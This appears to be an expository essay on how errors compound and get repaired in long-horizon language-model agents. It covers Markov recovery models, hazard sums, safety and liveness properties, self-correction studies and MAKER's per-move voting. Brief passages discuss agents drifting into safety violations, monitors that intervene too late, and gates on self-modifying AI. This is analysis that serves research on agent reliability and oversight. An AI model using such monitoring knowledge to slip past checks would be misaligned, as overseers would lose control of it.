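In the model, every error has the same chance of repair at every step, which isn't true of real errors. *SkillHorizon* (2026) tested five models on long tasks made by chaining skills. In its 64K workload band, agents recovered from 84.4% of failed checks within three further checks, and from 87.9% within seven. A constant recovery rate that gives 84.4% after three checks would give 98.7% after seven. So errors that remain after the first few attempts are much harder to fix than the average error. Recovery was lower in the 1M band, at 73.0% within seven checks.

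One likely reason is that only some errors are visible. A malformed command produces an error message, but a well-formed command that does the wrong thing runs without one. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) models these two kinds of error as separate contaminated states, each with its own recovery rate, although its chain does not include irreversible failure.

We can add that split to the three-state model while keeping q at 3% and b at 5%. Half the errors are visible and have a 50% chance of repair per step. The other half are silent, and the agent never repairs them. The average recovery rate is still 25%, but survival over 100 steps drops from 64% to 28% because the silent errors stay in the run until they become permanent. An average recovery rate can therefore make an agent look much safer than it is.

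An attempted repair also counts towards r only if it removes the error. Wang and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's model, annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 31%, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed it. Typically the agent made a new plan but kept the false belief that had spoiled the old one. These figures can't give a value for r because the sample leaves out the runs that repairs saved. In a broader sample, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that 69.5% of runs with a mistake never recovered to solve the task.

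### A direct route to failure

The zero in the first row of the matrix is optimistic. It assumes that a run always spends at least one step contaminated, with a chance to notice the error, before anything permanent happens. A single misdirected email can skip that stage. The following matrix extends Wang and colleagues' model with a direct route from clean to failed, which a run takes with probability v at each step:

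$$K_v=\begin{pmatrix}1-q-v & q & v\\ r & 1-r-b & b\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

If b is at least as large as v, every step carries a risk of at least v in either state, so survival over N steps is at most

$$(1-v)^N$$

This bound does not depend on the recovery rate r. With v at 0.0001, or one action in 10,000, survival over 10,000 actions is at most about 37%. Survival of 99% over the same number of actions requires v to be about one in a million or lower.

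The condition that b is at least v can fail. The agent that waited 81 turns for Alex Turner was probably less dangerous than a busy one, because it was doing nothing. A stuck agent can survive longer than the bound allows only if it does no work.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) estimated a quantity like v from agent runs. It sorts the state of a run into five levels, the last of which is a violation that the run cannot leave. In its fitted chain, a run at the "mild" level moves directly to a violation with a probability of 13% per step. Within five steps, 46.3% of runs at the mild level reach a violation, compared with 29.5% of runs at the "critical" level. If those estimates are right, a monitor that intervenes only once a run looks critical will miss many of the violations.

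*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that monitoring can't lower the hazard of an irreversible commitment if it only reacts once it detects trouble. This follows from the monograph's assumption that such a commitment happens instantly and that its hazard depends only on which actions are open to the agent. Removing the action does lower the hazard, as does delaying the action's effect, which the monograph counts as prevention. The assumption is too strict for language models, because checking before an action also lowers v, though skill at cleaning up afterwards raises only r.

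### When a run can survive forever

The hazards in these chains settle at a constant value, and real hazards may not. Survival is still the product of the terms 1-h_t, where h_t is the hazard at step t. As long as every hazard is below 1, the general condition is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-h_t)>0 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}h_t<\infty$$

Since 1-h is never more than e^(-h), the chance of surviving is at most e^(-S), where S is the sum of the hazards so far. If the hazards have an infinite sum, this bound goes to zero. If their sum is finite, the hazards after some step add up to less than one half, so the chance of failing after that step is also less than one half. The chance of reaching that step is positive because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so the chance of never failing is positive too.

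Failure can therefore be certain in the end even if the hazard falls. A hazard that shrinks like 1/t still has an infinite sum, which makes eventual failure certain, whereas one that shrinks like 1/t² has a finite sum. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports Weibull shapes of 0.6 to 0.9 for the falling hazards fitted to leading AI agents' results. Hazards with these shapes still have infinite sums.

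A constant hazard above zero also has an infinite sum, so any chain with fixed probabilities and a route to failure from every state will eventually fail with probability 1. *SafetyDrift* concludes that, without supervision, "every agent that begins executing will eventually violate safety". This conclusion follows from the kind of chain the paper fits. It would be a finding about agents only if their hazards stay constant over very long runs, which the fit can't establish.

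Getting the hazards to a finite sum can be expensive. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies an AI system that keeps proposing changes to itself, and a gate that accepts or rejects each one. The gate wrongly accepts an unsafe change at step n with probability δ_n, and Scrivens requires these probabilities to have a finite sum. (Scrivens calls the result "almost surely safe", which is too strong. A finite sum gives a positive chance of never failing, and that chance may be only one half.)

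If good and bad changes look partly alike, a gate that judges changes by their features can become stricter only by also rejecting more good ones. Scrivens proves that when δ_n shrinks like a power of n fast enough to have a finite sum, the rates at which the gate accepts good changes also have a finite sum, so useful changes eventually stop getting through. Some slower schedules escape this result, but a limit for finite runs still applies to them. In an illustration with a million proposals and error probabilities that add up to 1, a gate that judges by features can accept at most about 87 good changes. A gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe could accept about 500,000, because its hazard is zero at every step, but it works only for properties that someone can state and prove.

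Nobody runs an agent forever, of course. Over a finite run with small hazards, survival is close to

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_{t=1}^{n}h_t\Bigr)$$

so 99% survival requires a total hazard of about 1%, however it is spread over the steps, and the same sum runs on across many separate uses.

### Safety properties and bad prefixes

Computer scientists drew the line between these two kinds of requirement long before language models existed. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of executions, namely those that satisfy the requirement. A safety property rules out some "bad thing". Formally, P is a safety property if, for every execution σ,

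$$\sigma\notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall\beta:\ \sigma_i\beta\notin P$$

Here σ_i is the first i states of σ, and β is any continuation. If an execution violates the requirement, some finite opening part of it is already beyond repair by any continuation. Such an opening is usually called a bad prefix. For example, "Never show the payroll to anyone outside the finance team" is a safety property, and the bad prefix ends when someone outside the finance team opens the file.

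A liveness property instead requires a "good thing" to happen eventually, and it has no bad prefixes:

$$\forall\alpha\;\exists\beta:\ \alpha\beta\in P$$

A requirement is a liveness property if every finite run α has some continuation β that satisfies it. "The program eventually passes its tests" is a liveness property as long as the agent can keep editing. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. Most instructions to an agent have both parts, as in "fix the bug without deleting the customer's data."

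In the three-state model, a run enters the failed state when it completes a bad prefix, after which no good continuation exists. A contaminated run still has a good continuation, but the agent may have little chance of finding it. The value of r measures that chance.

A deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "Pass the tests eventually" is a liveness property, but "pass the tests within 1,000 actions" is a safety property, since a run of 1,000 actions without a pass is a bad prefix. With a fixed budget, even otherwise harmless mistakes can cause permanent failure if the agent spends too many steps on them. The damage from a leaked file is final immediately, whereas a slow bug fix becomes a permanent failure only when the budget runs out, and one wasted action still leaves most of the budget for recovery.

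A requirement with no bad prefix can still involve an irreversible action. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives the example of a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow each payment. The confirmation could still arrive however long the agent has waited, so no finite run breaks the rule. But if it never arrives, the agent can't reverse the payment. A gate that must immediately allow or block each payment can't enforce this rule, but a system that holds the payment until the confirmation arrives can. Holding the payment works only if the confirmation doesn't depend on it, so it works for a manager's approval but not for a shop's receipt.

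### How the cost of errors grows with length

Permanent failure is one measure of the damage from errors. Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert, instead measured the total penalty over a run. The main concern was again exposure bias, because the program's training examples show only the situations that the expert got into.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the length. Let a program make mistakes with probability ε per step in the situations that the expert visits, and let each step cost at most 1. Its total cost over T steps then exceeds the expert's by at most

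$$T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that the mistake can spoil.

The worst case does occur, up to a constant factor. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The program recovers from an error only when a second error happens to cancel the first. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the formula for this example gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, against 0.1 if mistakes did not carry over. The three-state model gives the same formula when b is zero and both q and r equal ε.

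The cost grows much more slowly when recovery is cheap. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The extra cost is then at most

$$uT\varepsilon$$

If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u stays small however long the run is, and the bound is linear in T. The three-state model with b at zero gives the same pattern. With q at 0.1% and no recovery, a run averages 4.9 contaminated steps in its first 100 and 18.8 in its first 200. With r at 25%, the averages are 0.39 and 0.78.

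In the linear bound, ε is the program's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, including those that follow its own mistakes, whereas in the quadratic bound, ε covers only the situations the expert reaches. So for the linear bound to apply, recovery must be possible, and the program must also have learned how to do it. In DAgger, Ross and colleagues' method, the program acts, the expert shows what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the process repeats with those answers added to the training data. Razied doubted that anyone could assemble this kind of dataset for language models. It was feasible for Super Mario Bros. because the expert was a planning program that could supply any number of answers.

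If a mistake is permanent, u can be as large as the number of steps remaining, which makes the linear bound quadratic again. Both bounds also cap the cost of each step at 1, so leaking payroll data can't count for more than T steps of ordinary mistakes. The bounds measure lost performance and are of little use for judging serious harm.

Later work showed that the quadratic growth depends on holding ε fixed. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) instead analyzes how performance depends on the number of recorded demonstrations, for plain copying with the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for training language models. If the expert is deterministic and the program uses one rule at every step, the gap between its performance and the expert's grows only linearly with length for a given number of demonstrations, even where recovery is impossible. The proof bounds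 the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in a run. Longer demonstrations contain more examples, so the error rate per step can fall as the runs get longer, much as in the case where e = k/n. The result assumes that the program could in principle match the expert exactly. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, performance relative to the expert did not get worse with length, though Foster and colleagues call their results for language generation more nuanced.

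With a fixed average error rate, the dependence on length returns. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) proves this with a task of T steps in which a model gets exactly one step wrong on every attempt, and that mistake makes the right answer unreachable. The model always fails, even though its average error rate is only 1/T, which is low when T is large.

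Even when recovery from an error is possible, a program trained by imitation may not learn to do it. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) measured what happens after an action error in robot controllers that learned by imitation and carry out several actions at a time. Among the states where it could determine whether errors grew, they commonly did. It concludes that designers who want recovery should train for it explicitly by exposing the controller to the deviations it will have to correct.

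## Can a model correct itself without outside feedback?

In the three-state model, the recovery rate could be set to any value. Researchers have tried to measure how often language models actually recover from errors. They have often studied the hardest setting, intrinsic self-correction, where a model must find and fix its own error without any signal from a tool, test or person that something is wrong.

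*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) splits self-correction into detecting that a solution is wrong, locating the first wrong step, and repairing it. Suppose a model is calculating the price of six £14 tickets with £5 off the total. It writes that 6 × 14 is 82 and answers £77. It detects the error if it flags £77 as wrong, locates it if it points to the multiplication, and repairs it if it ends up at £79. A model may also reach £79 without locating the error, by solving the whole problem again.

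A model that reviews its work also has to leave right answers alone. Let a be its accuracy before the review, f the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and w the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy afterwards is

$$a' = a(1-w) + (1-a)f$$

Reviewing its own answers raises a model's accuracy only if f/w is greater than a/(1-a), where a is the share of answers that were right before the review, f is the share of wrong answers the review fixes, and w is the share of right answers it makes wrong. For a model that is right 95% of the time, f must therefore be more than 19 times w.

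### Asking a model to review its answer

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again using the review. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems each model got right.

| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
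| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-4 answered 200 questions and got nine wrong at first, and its first review must have changed at least eight correct answers to wrong ones. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one review cut GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options on that test are often plausible, and asking a model to look for problems can push it towards one of them.

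Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, so a correct answer was never changed to a wrong one (w = 0). With that help, GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. But each question has five options, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random guess among the options not yet rejected would fix half the errors in two tries and reach about 88%. Other reported gains came from review prompts that explained the task better than the original prompt had. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the original prompt of one writing test, revision lowered the score from 81.8 to 75.1.

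### Training models to backtrack

The developers of those models had not trained them specifically to correct themselves. In 2024, Aviral Kumar and colleagues trained a model to do this with reinforcement learning. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kumar's team rewarded the model when its second attempt improved on its first, while keeping its first attempts close to what the original model would have written.

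Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 learned to backtrack through less direct training. Their developers let them write at length before answering and rewarded correct final answers. When a model writes "Wait" and fixes a mistake, it earns a reward it would otherwise have missed, so training can make such corrections more common. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted words like "wait" and "however" in training datasets. The typical example had none in ordinary datasets of instructions and answers. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, it had 30 in one and 170 in the other.

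Reasoning models backtrack often, but this rarely corrects an answer they have already reached. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models. They marked every place where a model reached a possible answer and compared each answer with the next. More than 90% of the checks left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The checking used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

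The 2% is a share of all checks, most of which had nothing to fix, so it doesn't measure how often checking fixes a wrong answer. If a model's first answers are right 75% of the time and checking adds 2.5 points, checking has fixed a tenth of the wrong answers, net of any right answers it made wrong.

Kang and colleagues also count only what happens after the first complete answer. If a model makes an arithmetic slip and catches it before giving any answer, that counts as getting it right the first time. They trained two ordinary models on solutions with either one or six successive answers, holding the total amount of text fixed. The six-answer version raised final accuracy by 4.05 points, of which 3.75 came from better first answers. They attribute this to the longer solutions, which show a model more ways to approach a problem. The models may also have learned to catch slips before their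 first answer, which this measurement can't detect.

Other studies have looked at what the checks contain. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) reports that only 30 to 40% of reflections by models similar to o1 were valid. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), most checks made after an answer repeated the earlier reasoning and rarely identified why an attempt had failed. *FoE* (2026) finds that models check less often and less deeply in the later solutions they try for the same problem.

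*Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models begin fewer self-checks when the prompt contains a lot of additional text. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of their reasoning improved accuracy, but it helped more when the extra text was removed and the reasoning was kept the same. Agents accumulate this kind of context over a long run.

The most useful recent figures on how often models repair individual errors come from tool use. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) used a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to mark every wrong step in runs by a Qwen3-8B agent and judge whether the agent later corrected it. The agent corrected 18.7% of its wrong steps, and it corrected every error in 14.2% of the runs that had any. The agent could see what its tools returned, so it wasn't correcting itself entirely without outside feedback.

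Not all of those errors caused failure. On τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, only about 7% of runs were either free of errors or fully repaired, yet the model passed about 34% of the tasks. Most successful runs must therefore have contained an unrepaired error. Here too, wrong steps are much more common than steps that cause failure.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the outcome, made the agent err less often but barely changed how often it recovered. Li and Cai then trained it on recoveries by restoring a saved state from a run that had gone badly, giving the agent a hint from a stronger model, and letting it continue. They removed the hint during training so that the agent would learn to recover without one. With this method, the agent repaired 2.5 percentage points more of its wrong steps than with ordinary reinforcement learning, a small gain for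 a method built around recovery.

### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, highlights a comparison in which the weaker model corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest corrected only 16.7%. Chen and colleagues warn that this pattern could get worse as models improve.

In Li's experiment on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, GPT-3.5 got 168 wrong and fixed 45 of them (27%) when asked to check its work. DeepSeek-Chat got 30 wrong and fixed five (17%). Three more fixes would have closed the gap, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap almost completely, at 20 to 34% for GPT-3.5 and 6 to 35% for DeepSeek. The third model, Claude 3 Haiku, fixed 29.1% of its errors. All three models are old, and none of them reasons at length before answering the way current models do.

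Li's explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. A model can easily spot a miscalculation on a second look, but if it has misread the question, it will probably misread it again. Li reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were miscalculations, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. But the models labelled their own errors, and DeepSeek's published shares of 44%, 33% and 22% cannot come from 30 errors, although they fit a sample of nine.

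Li's detection figures are also hard to interpret. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong and Claude only 10%, although Claude fixed slightly more of its own. Li showed the models only wrong solutions in this test, so a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100%. Li writes that hints about the error's location hurt every model, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from five to eight with hints. The models produced these hints themselves, so the hints may often have pointed to the wrong step.

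Even if the gap is real, stronger models may not be worse at correcting themselves, because a model that catches its easy mistakes while working leaves only hard ones for the review. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 40 problems out of 100, catches 30 of them while working, and fixes one of the other ten when asked to review. Its measured correction rate is 10%, although it has fixed 31 of its 40 mistakes. The number of errors that remain matters more to the user than this rate. In Li's experiment, 25 of DeepSeek's 500 answers and 123 of GPT-3.5's were still wrong after the review, assuming that it didn't make any right answers wrong.

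Other tests give the explanation mixed support. Tsui separated the depth of an error from its source by placing the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The "blind spot" is the proportional drop in accuracy when the error appears as the model's own. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the errors were as simple as 1 + 1 = 3. Depth can't explain this gap, because the error is the same in both positions.

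Appending "Wait" after the wrong answer shrank the blind spot by 89% on average, and fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of correction shrank it by 76% without that prompt. So the models often had the information needed to fix the error but didn't use it. But the "Wait" result probably overstates what a user would gain, because Tsui added the word only after answers already known to be wrong. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that prompting a model to reconsider its answers can also turn right ones wrong.

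Depth seems to matter for the errors models make naturally. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. They probably lacked the knowledge or ability to catch most of the rest, whoever appeared to have made them. Li and Cai's result fits less well. If training removes the shallow errors first, the recovery rate for the remaining errors should fall, but it stayed about the same.

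### The running-sum experiment

All of these studies look at one answer or one run at a time. Sinha and colleagues' running-sum experiment, mentioned earlier, tests how mistakes affect later steps.

In each turn, the model looks up one word's number in a dictionary of 100 words and adds it to a running total. The words come one at a time, so the model doesn't need to plan, and the dictionary is in its context, so it doesn't need to remember facts from training. The only difficulty is repeating this step many times.

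Sinha and colleagues score a turn as correct if the model changes the total by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong, so an old mistake isn't counted again in every later turn. Accuracy per turn still fell, and Qwen3-32B's chance of a flawless run dropped below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that drop, but the model's accuracy on the first turn was almost perfect.

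Models were almost perfect at either lookups or additions alone, even over many turns. When they received numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy slowly declined, so much of the difficulty came from tracking a changing value.

The decline had two likely causes. Models may get worse as their context gets longer, whatever it contains, or because it contains their own mistakes. In a normal run, the context grows and mistakes accumulate together, so Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose how many were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. If every planted answer is right, any drop since the first turn must come from length. Any further drop when more of the planted answers are wrong must come from the mistakes, because the length is the same.

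Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value even with a perfect history, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Length affected larger models much less. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But self-conditioning persisted in these models, and their accuracy still fell as planted errors increased.

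Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets models learn from examples in a prompt. A model trained to continue text will match a pattern of correct answers, and it may also match a pattern of wrong ones. An earlier result from Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, supports this idea. They asked models to multiply two five-digit numbers. The last digit of the product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, yet Llama 2-13B's average probability for the right last digit rose from 0.13 to 0.43 when they supplied all the earlier digits of the correct answer. Part of that gain may have come from revealing the answer's length, since in one example the models often ended their answer a digit too soon.

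Thinking removed self-conditioning in the running-sum test. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier total was wrong as when every one was right. Reinforcement learning may have made them favor correct answers over likely continuations. The software also deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn is less influenced by the ones before it.

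The models didn't refer to earlier totals in their reasoning, so they presumably added up the words again. This avoids an old mistake without detecting it, and it works because every word the user has named is still in the context.

Simpler remedies worked less well. Asking models to reason step by step, without training them to, did not remove the effect. Instructions to recheck the old total before each turn helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra writing soon filled their context and accuracy collapsed. The same instructions barely helped the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check.

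Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and searched for the longest list whose total they got right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the large models managed no more than six words. With it, the results were much better:

| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
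| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column applies the formula for a constant error rate. It counts only errors that remain in the final total, not those the model corrected while reasoning. The figures are rough because each leading model attempted only 20 to 50 lists. They also date from 2025, and the models that have since replaced these seem to have no published scores on this test.

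### Does thinking always protect a model?

Adding numbers is an unusually clean task, and later work suggests that thinking doesn't always help this much. Nam and colleagues placed a wrong answer in the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply, then asked the same question again. They tested three leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking turned on, and scores fell by as much as 38% on problems about geometric shapes and 40% on coding. In smaller models, repeating the mistake five times instead of once cut performance by another 14% or more.

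This setup makes copying easier than the running sum does. Nam and colleagues repeated one question, so the model could give the wrong answer again, whereas each turn of the running sum needs a new total. They also limited Gemini's thinking to 2,048 tokens, which may not have been enough for it to solve the problem from scratch.

Training can also reduce this effect, but only if it includes mistakes. Ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers didn't prevent the drop. When Nam and colleagues added artificial errors to the training conversations, models of 2 to 4 billion parameters did 43 to 60% better on contexts with errors than models trained the ordinary way. DAgger similarly taught programs what to do in situations their own mistakes had led to.

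Very small models can become more likely to repeat a tool call after it fails. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found this in models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Most of the increase came from simply having the call in the context, and marking it as failed raised the likelihood slightly further.

*Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), a follow-up on games, shows that once a failed move is in the context, its probability no longer depends much on how likely the model was to choose it before. A move the model would never have chosen becomes more likely, while a mistake it was already likely to make becomes less likely, though still common. Experiments that plant errors in the context may therefore overstate how much models repeat their own errors.

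That caution also applies to Sinha and colleagues' planted totals. The decline in their unedited runs was real, but some of it came from length. They also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20 to 48% resembled self-conditioning. Those estimates rest on their own judgement of written descriptions, and the sample included only failed runs.

The effect also depends on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports the opposite result for a counter that only goes up by one, tested on one family of models run without thinking. According to the paper, this result should not be extended to arithmetic.

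### What rising error rates do to each side

Self-conditioning raises the error rate above the constant e assumed in (1-e)^n, but only after the first mistake. Like the other dependent errors discussed earlier, it doesn't change the chance of a flawless run. But it makes a model less likely to recover from a mistake, and the reply to LeCun depends on such recoveries.

In the three-state model with no permanent failures, a 3% chance of a new error at each step and a 25% chance of repair kept a long run clean 89% of the time. If the text of old mistakes stays in the context after the agent repairs them, and this triples the chance of a new error to 9%, the clean share drops to 74%. If the same context also halves the recovery rate, the share drops to 58%. A fixed recovery rate measured after a single error would not reflect either change.

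The running-sum results count against LeCun's claim that compounding errors can't be fixed without a major redesign. The Qwen3 thinking models still write one token at a time, but they avoided self-conditioning through training and written reasoning. At least in this task, autoregressive models don't necessarily self-condition.

The studies give less support to the idea that models succeed on long tasks mainly by noticing and repairing mistakes. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, nearly all the gain came from better first answers, and in Li and Cai's, the ordinary training reduced errors without improving recovery from them. Miranda's guess that developers have mostly made errors rarer fits these results fairly well. The main uncertainty is how much correction happens inside the reasoning, before the model commits to an answer or an action.

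### Starting again with a clean record

If old mistakes in the context cause new ones, deleting them should help. In the running-sum task, a model kept going for longer when Sinha and colleagues showed it only its most recent turns. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) finds a similar benefit for short programs: small coding models do better when they write a new program from scratch than when they see and repair their failed one. Asking the model to reflect on the failure first made it less likely to reproduce nearly the same program. But with reflection, a model with 7 billion parameters did only as well as it did starting from scratch, while writing 2.5 times as many tokens.

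However, an agent's mistakes can also change files, bookings and databases. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the history looks clean but the mistake is still there. Agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. The researchers stopped 319 runs after an agent had entered a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from that point with different versions of the history. They measured recovery as the share of the next two or three unfinished or wrong entries that were right when the run ended.

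In one version, a note identified the wrong entry and gave the correct value. Recovery was 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. In another version, the history was edited to show the agent entering the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one. Recovery fell to 44%, compared with 50% with the original history. Both versions contained the correct value, but only the note made clear that the entry still needed fixing.

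They found the same pattern with a set of simulated phone and computer apps. When a database change had not taken effect, the share of tasks completed was 45% with a message reporting failure and 28% with a message reporting success. When the change had taken effect, the share was 38% with the failure message and 49% with the success message.

The mismatch also occurs without any editing. Of 1,074 original grid runs in which the agent declared the task finished, 393 still held a wrong value that the system had confirmed as entered. The system had stored what the agent asked it to, so the agent received no error message that might have prompted it to look again.

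## MAKER: checking every one of a million steps

A system can check each step before it takes effect instead of relying on an agent to notice its mistakes later. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, MAKER. It made no wrong moves in solving the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

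The puzzle starts with a stack of disks on one of three pegs. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Researchers at Apple tested the leading reasoning models of 2025 on it. The models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves, and failed with slightly more. On its own, gpt-4.1-mini gets about one move in 450 wrong, so its chance of making a million right moves in a row, (1-e)^n, is effectively zero.

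### One call for each move

MAKER makes a new call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy that determines every move. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, and software copies that position into the next prompt. The prompt leaves out all older moves, so MAKER avoids the long contexts and self-conditioning that hurt models in the running-sum test. As Meyerson and colleagues added disks, the error rate per move stayed about the same.

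For each move, the software collects several replies and counts them as votes. It accepts an answer once that answer has k more votes than any other. The full run used k = 3. Two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly.

The software also discards replies that show signs of confusion, meaning those that run past 750 tokens or break the required format, and samples new ones. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, against roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Long replies were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate. The benefit came on the few moves the model repeatedly got wrong, because the strict rules left fewer moves where the first two votes were both wrong. The format check also rejects any position in which a disk is missing or appears twice.

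### The voting formula

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes are for the same answer. This is the worst case, because a wrong answer builds a lead more slowly when the wrong votes are split among several answers. The right answer's lead goes up or down by one with each vote, and voting ends when the lead reaches k or -k. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which two gamblers start with k coins each and bet one coin per round until one of them has none.

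To find the chance that the right answer wins, take any sequence of votes in which it does, and let w be the number of wrong votes in it. The sequence has w + k right votes, so its probability is

$$p^{\,w+k}(1-p)^{w}$$

Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The wrong answer wins this new sequence, which has probability

$$p^{\,w}(1-p)^{w+k}$$

The original is (p/(1-p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever w is. Every race that the right answer wins has exactly one mirror image that it loses, so the odds of winning are p^k to (1-p)^k. The chance that the software commits the right answer is therefore

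$$P(\text{right})=\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

The table applies this to the 20-disk puzzle for a model with a 1% error rate per vote.

| Lead required (k) | Average votes per move | Chance of committing a wrong move | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 in 100 | effectively zero |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1 in 9,800 | effectively zero |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |
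| 5 | 5.1 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% |

Raising k by one adds about one call per move and makes a wrong move about 99 times rarer. To finish n steps without an error with probability s, the system needs a lead of approximately

$$k \ge \frac{\ln\bigl(n/\ln(1/s)\bigr)}{\ln\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)}$$

rounded up to a whole number. The number of steps appears only inside a logarithm, so k grows very slowly. With a 1% error rate and a target of 95%, a million steps need a lead of 4, a billion need 6 and a trillion need 7. The total number of calls grows like n ln n, only slightly faster than the task itself.

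This works only if each vote is on a single move. At a 1% error rate, a model asked for 1,000 moves at once would almost never get them all right, so matching answers would take a very long time to appear. Meyerson and colleagues show that the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves in each call.

They measured several models' error rates on a sample of moves, then projected the cost of a full run with a 95% chance of success:

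| Model | Error rate per vote | Lead needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |

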